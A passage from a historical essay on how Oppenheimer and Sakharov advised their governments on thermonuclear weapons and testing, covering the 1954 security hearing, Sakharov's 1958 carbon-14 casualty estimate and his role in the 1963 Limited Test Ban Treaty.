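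Nobody in power took it up. In a memorandum headed *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* (Foster), the acting secretary of defense had already asked the State Department and the AEC to reconsider the scale of the program because he thought recent progress was so significant. Henry Smyth, who had opposed the Super as an AEC commissioner in 1949, was now drafting ideas for exploiting the test's psychological effect. Officials in Acheson's own department were also cautious. One advised him, in a memorandum printed beside Lay's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), that no major new approach to disarmament was feasible before the end of the year. The official did not want to seem to suppress the panel's report, but urged Acheson to protect the advantage that earlier American proposals had won at the United Nations.

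In October, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett told Acheson and Dean to put the idea of postponement out of their minds and said that any papers about it should be destroyed. Truman wanted to hold the test after Election Day to keep it out of the campaign, but AEC advisers concluded that even a brief delay would be too wasteful. The AEC exploded the device, called Mike, on 1 November as planned.

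The panel's timing gave it little chance of success. Its members first discussed the idea six months before the test and made their case about two months before it, when equipment and crews were already heading for the Pacific. They were asking a president with only months left in office to halt a program he had ordered. Oppenheimer was also poorly placed to persuade officials by then, since many of them suspected him of wanting to stop the bomb any way he could. Bush, whom few people suspected, also went to Acheson and failed to persuade him. In 1954 Bush still thought that testing without first trying for such an agreement had been a grave mistake.

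### The charges

Strauss returned as chairman of the AEC in July 1953. He felt that the Soviet test that August had proved him right about the hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer dangerously wrong, and he sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent, a conclusion he based partly on Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated.

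Oppenheimer was by then only an occasional consultant, and his contract was due to expire at the end of June 1954. Rabi later told the hearing that the AEC could have stopped consulting him if it did not want his advice. Strauss let Oppenheimer know he could resign instead of facing charges. Oppenheimer refused because resigning would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve.

Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, sent Oppenheimer the charges on 23 December 1953. As an Army colonel in 1945, Nichols had forwarded Szilard's petition so that scientists with political ideas would keep to "proper channels." In his letter to Oppenheimer, he asked whether employing him would "endanger the common defense and security." Oppenheimer (1954) quoted those words back to him in *Oppenheimer Replies*.

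Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, which security officers had known about when they cleared him. The most damaging charge dated from 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer rejected the idea, but he waited months to report it and then told security officers a false story, which could have worried a reasonable official.

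The last group of charges concerned the hydrogen bomb. Nichols accused Oppenheimer of opposing it in 1949, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and slowing its development. He also accused Oppenheimer of persuading other outstanding scientists not to work on it. The Berkeley chemist Kenneth Pitzer, a former research director of the AEC, had told the FBI almost exactly the same thing in April 1952. Oppenheimer had given his 1949 advice in secret, at the AEC's request, through the committee Congress had created for that purpose, and Nichols now listed it among the reasons to distrust him.

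### The hearing

A three-man board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the army, chaired it and sat with Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. The proceeding was officially an inquiry, but the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, ran it like a prosecution. He had read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance to see. The transcript in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, shows that the AEC's side refused to give Garrison its witnesses' names in advance unless the board ordered it.

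Robb used the 1949 advice mainly to attack Oppenheimer's honesty. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed part of the cross-examination. Oppenheimer maintained that the GAC had opposed the Super only at that time. Robb then asked whether the annex he signed had said that such a bomb "should never be produced," and Oppenheimer had to agree. His first answer had some basis, because the main report was more cautious than the annex.

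Robb had more success when he asked Oppenheimer about Glenn Seaborg, the member who had missed the meeting. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had heard nothing from Seaborg. Robb then produced a letter of 14 October 1949 in which Seaborg reluctantly leaned toward building the bomb, and asked whether the earlier testimony was true. "No, that was not true," Oppenheimer replied. He had probably forgotten the letter, and the AEC had removed his classified papers from Princeton in December. But the omission was serious because, as chairman, he had put so much emphasis on the committee's unanimity.

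The witnesses divided largely by their views of the hydrogen bomb. All eight who testified against Oppenheimer had supported it in 1949, but five others who had favored it spoke for him, including Dean, Bradbury and the mathematician John von Neumann. Arthur Compton sent a letter affirming his loyalty. Bush told the board that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions."

Teller did the most damage because of his reputation. In 1952 he had told the FBI that Oppenheimer might resent work that could surpass his own achievements, and that Oppenheimer should have no further part in military planning. He had also asked it to keep some of his remarks from other scientists, since he would have to give up his work if they found out. When he testified openly in 1954, he did not question Oppenheimer's loyalty, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands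 which I understood better, and therefore trust more."

Teller also claimed that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945, scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and built the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier. He assumed that more people would have found the workable design sooner, but Bethe thought that only an unpredictable inspiration had produced it. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Oppenheimer's defenders praised Teller's genius, while Teller described his own idea as a natural result of earlier work. Neither side could prove its case. But the delay between 1945 and 1949 had many causes, including the shortage of tritium and the general return of scientists to universities. Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton had also advised against the Super in 1945.

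On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, with Evans dissenting. All three members considered him loyal, but Gray and Morgan found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about employing him again, and they faulted him for not supporting the program enthusiastically. By that standard, an adviser who obeyed decisions and kept every secret could still lose his clearance for not showing enthusiasm.

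The AEC commissioners voted four to one on 29 June to deny Oppenheimer's clearance, a day before his contract would have expired. The majority relied on his associations and on what they called defects of character, above all his false statements about Chevalier. They avoided the board's argument about enthusiasm. One of the four, Thomas Murray, also called him disloyal. Smyth, the only scientist on the commission, dissented.

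The majority therefore did not formally punish Oppenheimer for his advice, but he probably would not have faced a hearing if he had not given it. The security officers' information about his past was old, and the people who pressed for his removal, from Pitzer in 1952 to Borden and Strauss in 1953, had become hostile to him over the hydrogen bomb.

### What it did to other advisers

In February 1950 Strauss told the FBI's director that the Fuchs case would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly." Many scientists expected the Oppenheimer case to make advisers just as careful about what they said in confidence.

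The GAC discussed the case with Strauss after the decision. Several members described a very grave morale problem in the AEC's laboratories. Rabi, now chairman, asked what would happen next, because people feared that security officers would start a drive against anyone with doubtful friends or relatives. Strauss assured the committee this fear was unfounded. He thought it had helped at Los Alamos that Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb had carried no weight in the decision.

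The case did not lead to a general purge, and eminent scientists, at least, could defend Oppenheimer and continue as advisers. Rabi and Bethe had both opposed the Super and testified for Oppenheimer, yet Rabi kept the chair until 1956 and Bethe kept his clearance. Von Neumann, who had always supported the Super, also testified for him and became an AEC commissioner in 1955. Smyth left the AEC a few months after his dissent.

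It is harder to tell what advisers stopped writing. The hearing had shown that a confidential paper could become evidence against its author five years later, and that leaving a letter out of a discussion could count as deceit. An adviser who decided not to make an argument for fear of this would leave no record of it, so the surviving documents probably understate the hearing's effect, but they cannot show how large it was.

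The case also removed an experienced adviser while the government was debating whether to halt nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about twice the expected force, and its fallout hit Japanese fishermen. The protests abroad troubled Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, so much that they considered a joint halt to testing with the Soviet Union. In May, Eisenhower said he worried about a future that held "nothing but more and more bombs." Strauss, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs all opposed a halt, and Eisenhower reluctantly agreed with them on 23 June.

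Oppenheimer had proposed a related agreement two years earlier, but he was waiting for the AEC's verdict and could not advise anyone. His advice might not have changed the result, since the military also objected and Rabi was still available. But Strauss, who had opposed the halt and brought the case against Oppenheimer, had the best access to Eisenhower of any official on atomic questions.

The hearing also hurt the winning side. Many physicists whose respect and affection Teller wanted shunned him. That autumn a popular book credited him with saving the country from Oppenheimer's obstruction. Fermi publicly criticized the book, and Bradbury called a press conference to insist that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon. Teller tried to make peace by writing an article that credited 51 scientists, but the division among physicists lasted a generation.

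Oppenheimer was freer to speak after he lost his clearance, but he made little use of that freedom. He lectured and wrote about science and society but did not sign the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in 1955 or join the Pugwash movement. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos before the first test and never had comparable access, did far more to bring scientists together against nuclear war.

### The 2022 order

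Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's responsibilities, vacated the 1954 decision on 16 December 2022. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) calls the original proceeding "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and cites later evidence of bias. Historians had found, for example, that the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. Nichols had also sent the commissioners a memorandum that recast the charges, and the defense could never answer it.

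Granholm based her order on the unfair process and the motives behind it, and did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance. She concluded that the AEC's leaders had cared less about protecting secrets than about discrediting Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons.

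## Sakharov inside the Soviet program, 1948 to 1963

On 31 December 1953, eight days after Kenneth Nichols sent Oppenheimer the charges against him, the Soviet government secretly awarded Andrei Sakharov a Stalin Prize for his work on the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov was 32 and the youngest full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The prize brought him a large sum of money, a car and a country house. Over the next ten years he designed more powerful bombs, calculated how many people their tests would harm, and repeatedly asked his government to stop testing them.

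### How he came to the bomb

In June 1948 the authorities set Igor Tamm to work on a hydrogen bomb and put Sakharov, his former student, in the group. Sakharov had refused earlier offers of weapons work, but this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent," he wrote in his memoirs, quoted in sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. He did not object, and in an autobiographical essay published by The New York Review of Books he recalled that he had no doubt a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for "the balance of power throughout the world."

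That autumn he refused to join the Communist Party. He told a security general that he could not accept the arrests of innocent people or the brutal treatment of the peasants, a remark that could have ruined someone less useful to the weapons program.

Within two months Sakharov had proposed a design that his colleagues called the layer cake, a fission bomb surrounded by alternating shells of uranium and fusion fuel. The explosion compressed and heated the fuel, fusion released neutrons, and the neutrons split the uranium. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953 at 400 kilotons, nearly 30 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein (2014), in *Sakharov's turning point*, attributes only 80 kilotons of that to fusion. There was also a limit to how powerful the design could be. In early 1954 Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich and their colleagues found a two-stage design without that limit,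 the Soviet counterpart of the Teller-Ulam bomb.

Sakharov's share in these weapons is hard to separate from his colleagues'. He thought the title "father of the hydrogen bomb" misrepresented a collective invention, though he claimed several key ideas. Ilkaev (2021), in *Эта работа*, an article from the weapons center at Sarov, names him as a key participant in developing Soviet thermonuclear weapons, including the bombs of 1953, 1955 and 1961. Officials also used a report of his to set the weight of a future warhead. Engineers then designed the R-7 missile to carry that warhead, and the R-7 later launched the first satellite.

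From March 1950 Sakharov lived at Sarov, which its scientists called the Installation. Prisoners had built it, and every morning columns of them marched past his windows, accompanied by guard dogs. Yet when Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was under the influence of "a great man's death." The letter soon made him blush. He later explained that he had put so much of himself into making the country strong enough to ensure peace that he needed an illusory world to justify that effort.

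Sakharov gave up his illusions about Stalin but kept much of the argument about peace. His colleague Altshuler recalls him saying more than once that the nuclear balance between the superpowers had for years been a major reason there had been no third world war. He added that the growing arsenals were making the balance less and less stable.

### The test of November 1955

The designers built the first Soviet two-stage bomb to yield 3 megatons but reduced the yield to about half that for the test, partly to limit fallout. The first attempt to test it, on 20 November 1955, failed because clouds hid the target after the bomber had taken off. By the time the bomber turned back with the live bomb, ice had formed on the runway. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, drove out to inspect the airfield. Sakharov assured him that a crash was unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. Soldiers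 cleared the ice, and the plane landed safely.

They tried again two days later, when the air was warmer higher up than near the ground. A shock wave travels faster in warm air, so the upper part got ahead and the wave bent back toward the ground, striking distant places much harder than anyone had predicted. A trench 36 kilometers from the explosion collapsed and killed a young soldier. In a settlement 55 kilometers away, people left their shelter after the flash to look at the cloud. A two-year-old girl stayed inside playing with blocks, and the shelter collapsed on her. In another village, the ceiling of a hospital ward came down. Sakharov thought that a more experienced team would have noticed the warm layer and waited.

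The bomb had worked, with a yield of 1.6 megatons, and the scientists and officers held a banquet that evening. Sakharov gave the first toast. He hoped that all their devices would explode as successfully, but "always over test sites and never over cities." The room went quiet. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, then told a story about an old man who prays before an icon, "Guide me, harden me." His wife tells him to pray only to be hard, because she can do the guiding herself. Nedelin proposed a toast to getting hard.

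Sakharov felt as if Nedelin had lashed him with a whip. He understood the joke to mean that scientists should make the weapon and leave its use to the party and the military. He wrote that he had already known this, but only abstractly. Oppenheimer's Scientific Panel had volunteered in 1945 that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions, but Nedelin gave Sakharov no choice about leaving those questions to others.

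Sakharov described the scene in memoirs he wrote decades later. The historian Edward Geist, who has examined the published Soviet documents, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the memoirs are not always reliable. They are still the best evidence of what Sakharov thought the evening meant. He did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity."

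### The carbon-14 calculation

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov for an article against the American "clean bomb," according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Such a bomb would get nearly all its energy from fusion and so avoid most of the radioactive fragments that fission produces. Edward Teller had used the prospect of clean bombs to turn Eisenhower against a test ban. In December 1957 the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that fusion also releases neutrons, which would make radioactive carbon in the air. Sakharov set out to calculate how many people the carbon would harm.

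*Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) begins by estimating how many neutrons a nuclear explosion releases. A one-megaton fission explosion splits about 60 kilograms of uranium or plutonium and releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons into the air. Lithium deuteride, the usual fusion fuel, releases almost as many for the same energy. A "clean" bomb, which gets most of its energy from fusion, therefore produces about as much radioactive carbon as a fission bomb of the same yield.

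Nitrogen nuclei in the air capture the neutrons and turn into carbon-14, which takes more than 5,500 years to decay by half. It behaves chemically like ordinary carbon, so it spreads through the air and the oceans and enters every living thing.

Sakharov estimated the dose from the bomb's carbon-14 using measurements of natural carbon-14, which cosmic rays produce continuously. Scientists had measured its production rate and the amount in living matter, and from these he calculated how much radiation each new atom would eventually cause. Someone who could live through the whole effect of a one-megaton explosion, over thousands of years, would receive 0.00075 roentgen, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10 roentgens he took as the natural dose in a 60-year life.

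Such a dose would make nobody visibly ill. But a single ionization can alter a gene, so Sakharov assumed that the risk is proportional to the dose, with no safe threshold. On that assumption, the total harm depends only on humanity's combined dose, however many people share it and whenever they live.

He then needed the risk per roentgen. Mutations caused hereditary disease in about 2 percent of births, and natural radiation of 10 roentgens caused about 5 percent of mutations. Together these gave one case for every 10,000 roentgens. Sakharov estimated that cancer, damage to the immune system and premature aging would at least triple the figure. For the population of the next few thousand years he assumed 30 billion:

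30 billion people × 0.00075 roentgen × 0.0003 cases per roentgen ≈ 6,750 cases

Sakharov rounded his intermediate figures and got 6,600 victims per megaton. He estimated that radioactive strontium and cesium from fission would add about half that number, most of them within two generations, for a total of about 10,000 per megaton. Later accounts often call these deaths, but he also counted people with illnesses they might survive. He estimated that all tests so far totaled 50 megatons and would therefore cause 500,000 victims. The actual total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons.

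Sakharov also answered the argument that cosmic rays expose people to more radiation than tests do. He wrote that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's deaths, and that this did not make war normal. He rejected a comparison with car accidents because cars improve people's lives and careless drivers can be held to account, whereas every test harms people and nobody can ever prove which ones.

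Teller argued in a book the same year that testing shortened the average life by about two days, far less than smoking. But two days for each of the 2.5 billion people then alive adds up to more than 13 million years. Sakharov and Teller disagreed less about the size of the risk than about whether a government is responsible for a very small harm to each of a great many strangers.

### How the estimate has held up

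By Sakharov's estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton, the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union tested in October 1961 would harm 500,000 people, 330,000 of them through carbon-14 alone. His assumptions imply a somewhat lower total, because only about 3 percent of the bomb's energy came from fission.

The physicist Frank von Hippel repeated Sakharov's calculation in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), covering all atmospheric tests up to the last one in 1980, a total of 440 megatons. He took the radiation dose from a United Nations committee, which assumed a future population of 10 billion. He took the cancer risk, 5 to 20 percent per sievert (roughly 100 roentgens), from a 2006 report by the US National Academies. He estimated that the tests would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses over thousands of years. Sakharov's method gives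 about 3 million, because Sakharov had assumed too many people and too low a risk, and the two errors largely cancelled out. By von Hippel's figures, the carbon-14 from the 1961 bomb would cause roughly 150,000 to 590,000 illnesses.

Two findings suggest a lower number. Burning coal and oil adds ordinary carbon to the air, which dilutes the carbon-14. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 30 percent between 1958 and 2020, and the dose fell in proportion. Studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have also not demonstrated the hereditary damage that made up a third of Sakharov's estimate.

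The assumption that no dose is safe matters more than either of these. Researchers cannot test it by counting victims, because a few million cases spread over thousands of years could not be distinguished from all the other cancers, so they have to extrapolate from people who received larger doses. Some critics believe that the body fully repairs the damage from small doses. A reader's comment on Project Syndicate's *Unhappy Birthday, Andrei Sakharov* goes further, claiming that low and medium doses are harmless and that Sakharov was wrong. The comment offers no data, but the question is still disputed. American regulators have relied on the no-threshold assumption for decades, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider it.

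If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and it lies above the natural level of radiation, carbon-14 would harm practically none of the people Sakharov counted as victims. If small doses are harmful but less so than he assumed, there would be fewer victims. For example, at a tenth of his risk, the 1961 bomb would still harm about 33,000 people. The National Academies' estimates, which von Hippel used, also assume that there is no threshold.

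### A paper that suited Soviet policy

On 31 March 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. The United States and Britain wanted to finish their planned tests first. An article by Sakharov, a leading Soviet physicist, on the dangers of testing made both countries look irresponsible, and Khrushchev personally approved a popular version. It appeared in several languages in a magazine for foreign readers, but people in the Soviet Union could not get it.

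The technical paper came out in a Soviet journal that June and attracted almost no attention in the West, although the US government was having the journal translated. It eventually reached Linus Pauling, the American chemist who led the scientists' campaign against testing. Pauling published a similar estimate in 1958. In a letter of August 1962 held by Oregon State University (1962), he quoted Sakharov's figure of 6,600 from an English-language book published in Moscow.

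Sakharov took little risk in publishing the paper, since his superiors had asked for it and Khrushchev, the head of government, wanted it read abroad. But his figures applied to Soviet bombs as much as to American ones, and he kept using them after Khrushchev changed his mind.

### The objections of 1958 and 1961

The Americans and British had gone on testing, and within months Khrushchev ordered Soviet tests to resume. Sakharov believed that such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union. He persuaded Kurchatov to fly to Yalta, where Khrushchev was staying, and argue that computer calculations and limited experiments could replace full tests. Kurchatov was the most senior scientist in the program and could get a hearing that Sakharov could not, but Khrushchev turned him down. Soviet tests began again on 30 September 1958. All three powers stopped testing that November after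 completing their planned tests, and the pause lasted almost three years.

Kurchatov died in 1960, so Sakharov made the next objection himself. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume in the autumn. Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected. He passed Khrushchev a note during the meeting, warning that new tests would help the United States improve its weapons and would damage the talks on a test ban and disarmament.

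Khrushchev put the note in his pocket and invited everyone to dinner. At the table he talked about it for half an hour or more, growing red in the face. He said Sakharov was a good scientist but was poking his nose where it did not belong. "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists," he said. He argued that the Soviet Union had to act from a position of strength, even if it could not say so aloud, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

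Khrushchev gave foreigners a different explanation. On 6 September he defended the tests to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, as a response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). His main reason, however, was to put pressure on the West over Berlin, which Sakharov's warning about the talks did not address. The warning was still sound. Kennedy soon resumed American testing, and in 1962 the United States set off more than 30 nuclear explosions in the Pacific.

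Khrushchev did not punish Sakharov for contradicting him in front of colleagues, and Sakharov went on to direct the project that built the largest nuclear bomb in history. Oppenheimer, by contrast, had lost his clearance after giving unwelcome advice in confidence.

### The 50-megaton bomb

The project came out of the same Kremlin meeting. Khrushchev apparently asked for proposals for the new tests, and someone suggested a 100-megaton bomb. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that some Russian authors credit the suggestion to the physicist Yuri Trutnev. Sakharov wrote that he had been thinking about such a bomb well before any formal request. He managed the work, and Trutnev and several other young physicists did much of the design work. They had less than four months. Just before the test, a colleague argued that the bomb would fail, and Sakharov changed the design to reduce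 the risk.

Sakharov continued partly because he still believed that Soviet strength helped to prevent war. He also trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes and freed many political prisoners, and followed his orders. And he hoped that a bomb big enough to be "an absolute record" would make this test series so productive that nobody would ask for another series.

Sakharov used his position to make the test less harmful. In most hydrogen bombs, at least half the energy comes from an outer layer of uranium-238, which splits when neutrons from fusion strike it. He replaced this layer with lead, which halved the bomb's power and removed nearly all the fission. At full power, the bomb would have released about half as many fission products as all the tests before the 1958 pause combined. By his 1958 figures, the change also reduced the expected number of victims of carbon-14 from the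 test from 660,000 to 330,000.

Someone else might have made the same change. The designers of the 1955 bomb had also tested it at half strength, and Khrushchev told a party congress that a full explosion might "break our own windows." Even so, the restraint took effect, and only an insider could have applied it.

Despite the hope that a record explosion would end testing, the Soviet Union kept testing powerful bombs for another year. In 1961 and 1962, the Soviet Union and the United States together exploded 264 megatons, more than five times the total Sakharov had used for his estimate of half a million victims.

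Some of the bomb's designers later claimed it had brought about the 1963 treaty. Wellerstein considers the bomb's legacy ambiguous. The resumption of testing and the huge explosions made fallout a leading issue again, but they also revived an older American interest in giant bombs. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, had made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority in 1957. In March 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara formally asked for the most powerful bomb a B-52 could carry. The United States could learn little about such weapons from underground tests, so interest in them was a reason to oppose a ban.

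After the test, Sakharov worried that his bomb was useless in war because an enemy could easily shoot down the plane that carried it. He imagined a huge torpedo, launched from a submarine, that would destroy an enemy port. He described it to Rear Admiral Fomin, who was disgusted and told him that sailors fought armed opponents in open battle. Sakharov felt ashamed and dropped the idea. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* notes that Stalin had endorsed a similar torpedo in 1952 and describes Sakharov as working conscientiously "but also from inertia." At this time he objected to the harm done by tests, but not yet to designing weapons, even ones meant for cities.

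The program probably no longer depended on Sakharov. Leonid Feoktistov, a designer at the rival laboratory, saw the 1961 bomb as only "an increase in weight and size." The bomb's designers disagreed, but they had built it on a principle that Trutnev and Yuri Babaev had worked out by 1958. They could probably have produced a similar bomb without Sakharov, perhaps a little later. His ideas of 1948 and 1954 would have been much harder to replace.

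### The duplicate test of September 1962

By 1962 two laboratories, Sakharov's at Sarov and a newer one in the Urals, had designed very similar warheads of the same calculated power. The ministry planned to test both and choose between them. Sakharov thought the designers would learn almost nothing from the second test and that it would double the number of victims.

Sakharov first tried to persuade Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear program, and failed. He then proposed to the head of the rival laboratory that Sarov give up its own test and let the other warhead win. The rival warhead exploded as predicted on 25 September. It was slightly heavier than Sarov's, which mattered to the military because missiles had to carry it, and the ministry kept the second test scheduled.

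Sakharov telephoned Slavsky and threatened to resign. "We're not holding you by the throat," the minister answered. Sakharov then reached Khrushchev by phone in Ashkhabad, in Soviet Central Asia, and begged him to intervene. Time's *The Dissident ANDREI SAKHAROV* reports that Khrushchev promised to look into a postponement. But Slavsky had secretly moved the test up by several hours, and the bomb went off before anyone could stop it. Most accounts date the test to 27 September, but Time dates it to 26 September. Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept. He said the most terrible lesson of his life was that "you can't sit on two chairs at once."

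The 1962 defeat hurt Sakharov more than the earlier ones because he could not blame it on diplomacy he did not understand. In 1961 Khrushchev could claim to know more than he did about Kennedy and Berlin. In 1962 the question was whether designers could learn enough about one warhead from a test of another, and few people in the country were better able to answer it. Although Sakharov had access to the minister and the head of government, and had offered to sacrifice his own laboratory's interests, officials who wanted to complete their program defeated him by changing a timetable.

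On 28 September Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about ending nuclear tests (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). Sakharov did not carry out his threat to resign. He decided to stay at the Installation and devote himself to ending the tests that harmed people.

### The suggestion of a partial ban

The test-ban talks had been stuck for years on inspection. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of tremors that might be earthquakes or secret underground tests, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow each year. Explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space caused the fallout and were much easier to detect from abroad. A treaty that banned only these would stop the fallout and avoid the dispute over inspectors.

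Viktor Adamsky, who worked under Sakharov and had helped design the 50-megaton bomb, proposed this to him. According to sakharov.space, Adamsky drafted a memorandum to Khrushchev in the spring of 1963, arguing that such a ban could succeed if the Soviet Union took the initiative. Sakharov supported it enthusiastically and used his connections to get it to the leadership quickly. In the essay in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov gave the year as 1962 and described taking a friend's idea to the minister at a government sanatorium, where a deputy foreign minister was also staying.

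Khrushchev publicly proposed a ban of this kind on 2 July 1963. The American and British governments had been working on a treaty for years, and their negotiators met him in Moscow on 15 July. The three countries agreed on a draft before the end of the month and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

Accounts differ widely on how much influence Sakharov had. sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist* states that a breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev. The American Institute of Physics also credits him with finally persuading the Soviet leadership. Von Hippel, citing Sakharov's memoirs, writes that this time the leadership listened. In the essay, Sakharov himself wrote only that it was "possible" his initiative had helped, and he pointed out that Eisenhower had made a similar proposal earlier.

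Khrushchev already knew that a partial ban was possible without Sakharov or Adamsky telling him. He had rejected Eisenhower's version, and the news summary *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* records that in September 1961 he rejected Kennedy's proposal to outlaw tests in the atmosphere. Something had made him willing to accept a partial ban by 1963.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most obvious cause. It brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and afterwards both leaders wanted an agreement. Protests against fallout had also been growing worldwide, and in 1961 Nehru had warned Khrushchev about world opinion. The Soviet Union also had less to lose from a ban. It had exploded 236 megatons between 1958 and 1962, three times as much as the United States, Britain and France together, and McNamara told Congress that very powerful bombs were the one area of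 testing in which the Americans were not ahead. A ban on atmospheric tests would make the Soviet lead hard to overtake, and both countries could still improve smaller weapons underground.

All these pressures would have existed without the memorandum, but it may have helped in a way that foreign proposals could not. In 1961 Khrushchev had told Sakharov that the country needed tests to be strong. Two years later, designers of his most powerful bomb were advising him that the country could do without tests in the atmosphere. They also offered him a way to present an American idea as a Soviet initiative. Sakharov and Adamsky most likely made the decision easier, and perhaps quicker, for a leader who was already moving toward it.

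Bringing the treaty forward even slightly could have spared many people. The two superpowers exploded about 11 megatons a month in 1961 and 1962. If they had returned to that rate, each month without a treaty would have meant 110,000 more victims by Sakharov's estimate. By the same estimate, the bomb he had directed in 1961 would harm several hundred thousand people, so he would have had to bring the treaty forward by a few months to offset that one test.

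The treaty did little to slow weapons development, and Sakharov never claimed it had. He valued it for the lives it saved and as a step away from nuclear war, and he was proud of his part in it. From the autumn of 1963 he spent more time on pure physics. But he stayed at the Installation for almost five more years, partly because he believed his presence there could be "decisively important" in some future crisis.

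## Sakharov's break with the program and his influence from outside, 1964 to 1989

Sakharov kept designing weapons after the 1963 treaty, but he spent more of his time in Moscow, where he met people who opposed the government. In 1964 he spoke out in the Academy of Sciences against a follower of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who had led the official campaign against genetics. In 1966 he signed a letter opposing the rehabilitation of Stalin and joined a silent protest on Pushkin Square for political prisoners.

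In February 1967 Sakharov wrote privately to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asking him to release four young people arrested for circulating banned writings. sakharov.space's *Chapter 4. The Turning Point* reports that afterward Yefim Slavsky, the minister who had outmaneuvered Sakharov over the 1962 test, told physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician. Sakharov lost one of his posts and half his pay, though he remained deputy scientific director of the weapons laboratory. He could still telephone Brezhnev, and that year he called to ask him to protect Lake Baikal from industrial pollution. Brezhnev avoided the subject, and the two men never spoke again.

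### The letter on missile defenses

In July 1967 Sakharov sent the Soviet leadership a secret letter advising it to accept a US proposal for a moratorium on antimissile defenses. According to AIP's *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, he thought these defenses were extremely dangerous even though their purpose was to protect people.

Fear of retaliation kept each country from attacking the other. If one built missile defenses, the other would build more missiles to get through them, speeding up the arms race. Defenses could also make a first strike more tempting. A system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack. A government that trusted its defenses might therefore expect to strike first and escape retaliation.

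In the newspaper letter *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, Elena Bonner (1999), his second wife, added that he would have allowed a small system to stop one or several missiles from an outlaw regime. She may have stressed this because Americans were then debating whether to permit such a system.

Sakharov's advice contradicted Soviet leaders' public position. A month earlier, Premier Alexei Kosygin had opposed limits on missile defenses at a meeting with President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Soviet leaders had been more flexible in private. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, recalls that in March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington to explore such limits, provided they were combined with limits on offensive missiles.

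Sakharov also wanted to make the case in public. He submitted an article along with the letter, hoping that Western scientists could use it to restrain the "hawks" in their own countries, as he believed they had done before the test ban treaty. The leadership told him it was "unsuitable for publication."

Soviet policy soon changed anyway. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records that American and Soviet scientists met privately in Moscow in December 1967, with limits on missile defenses on the American agenda. In June 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. Sakharov's letter may have helped officials who already favored talks, but there is no evidence that it did, and Moscow had begun exploring the idea more than a year before he wrote it.

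### The 1968 essay

After the leadership refused to publish his article, Sakharov decided to act on his own. In February 1968, encouraged by the democratic reforms in Czechoslovakia, he began a long essay, "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom."

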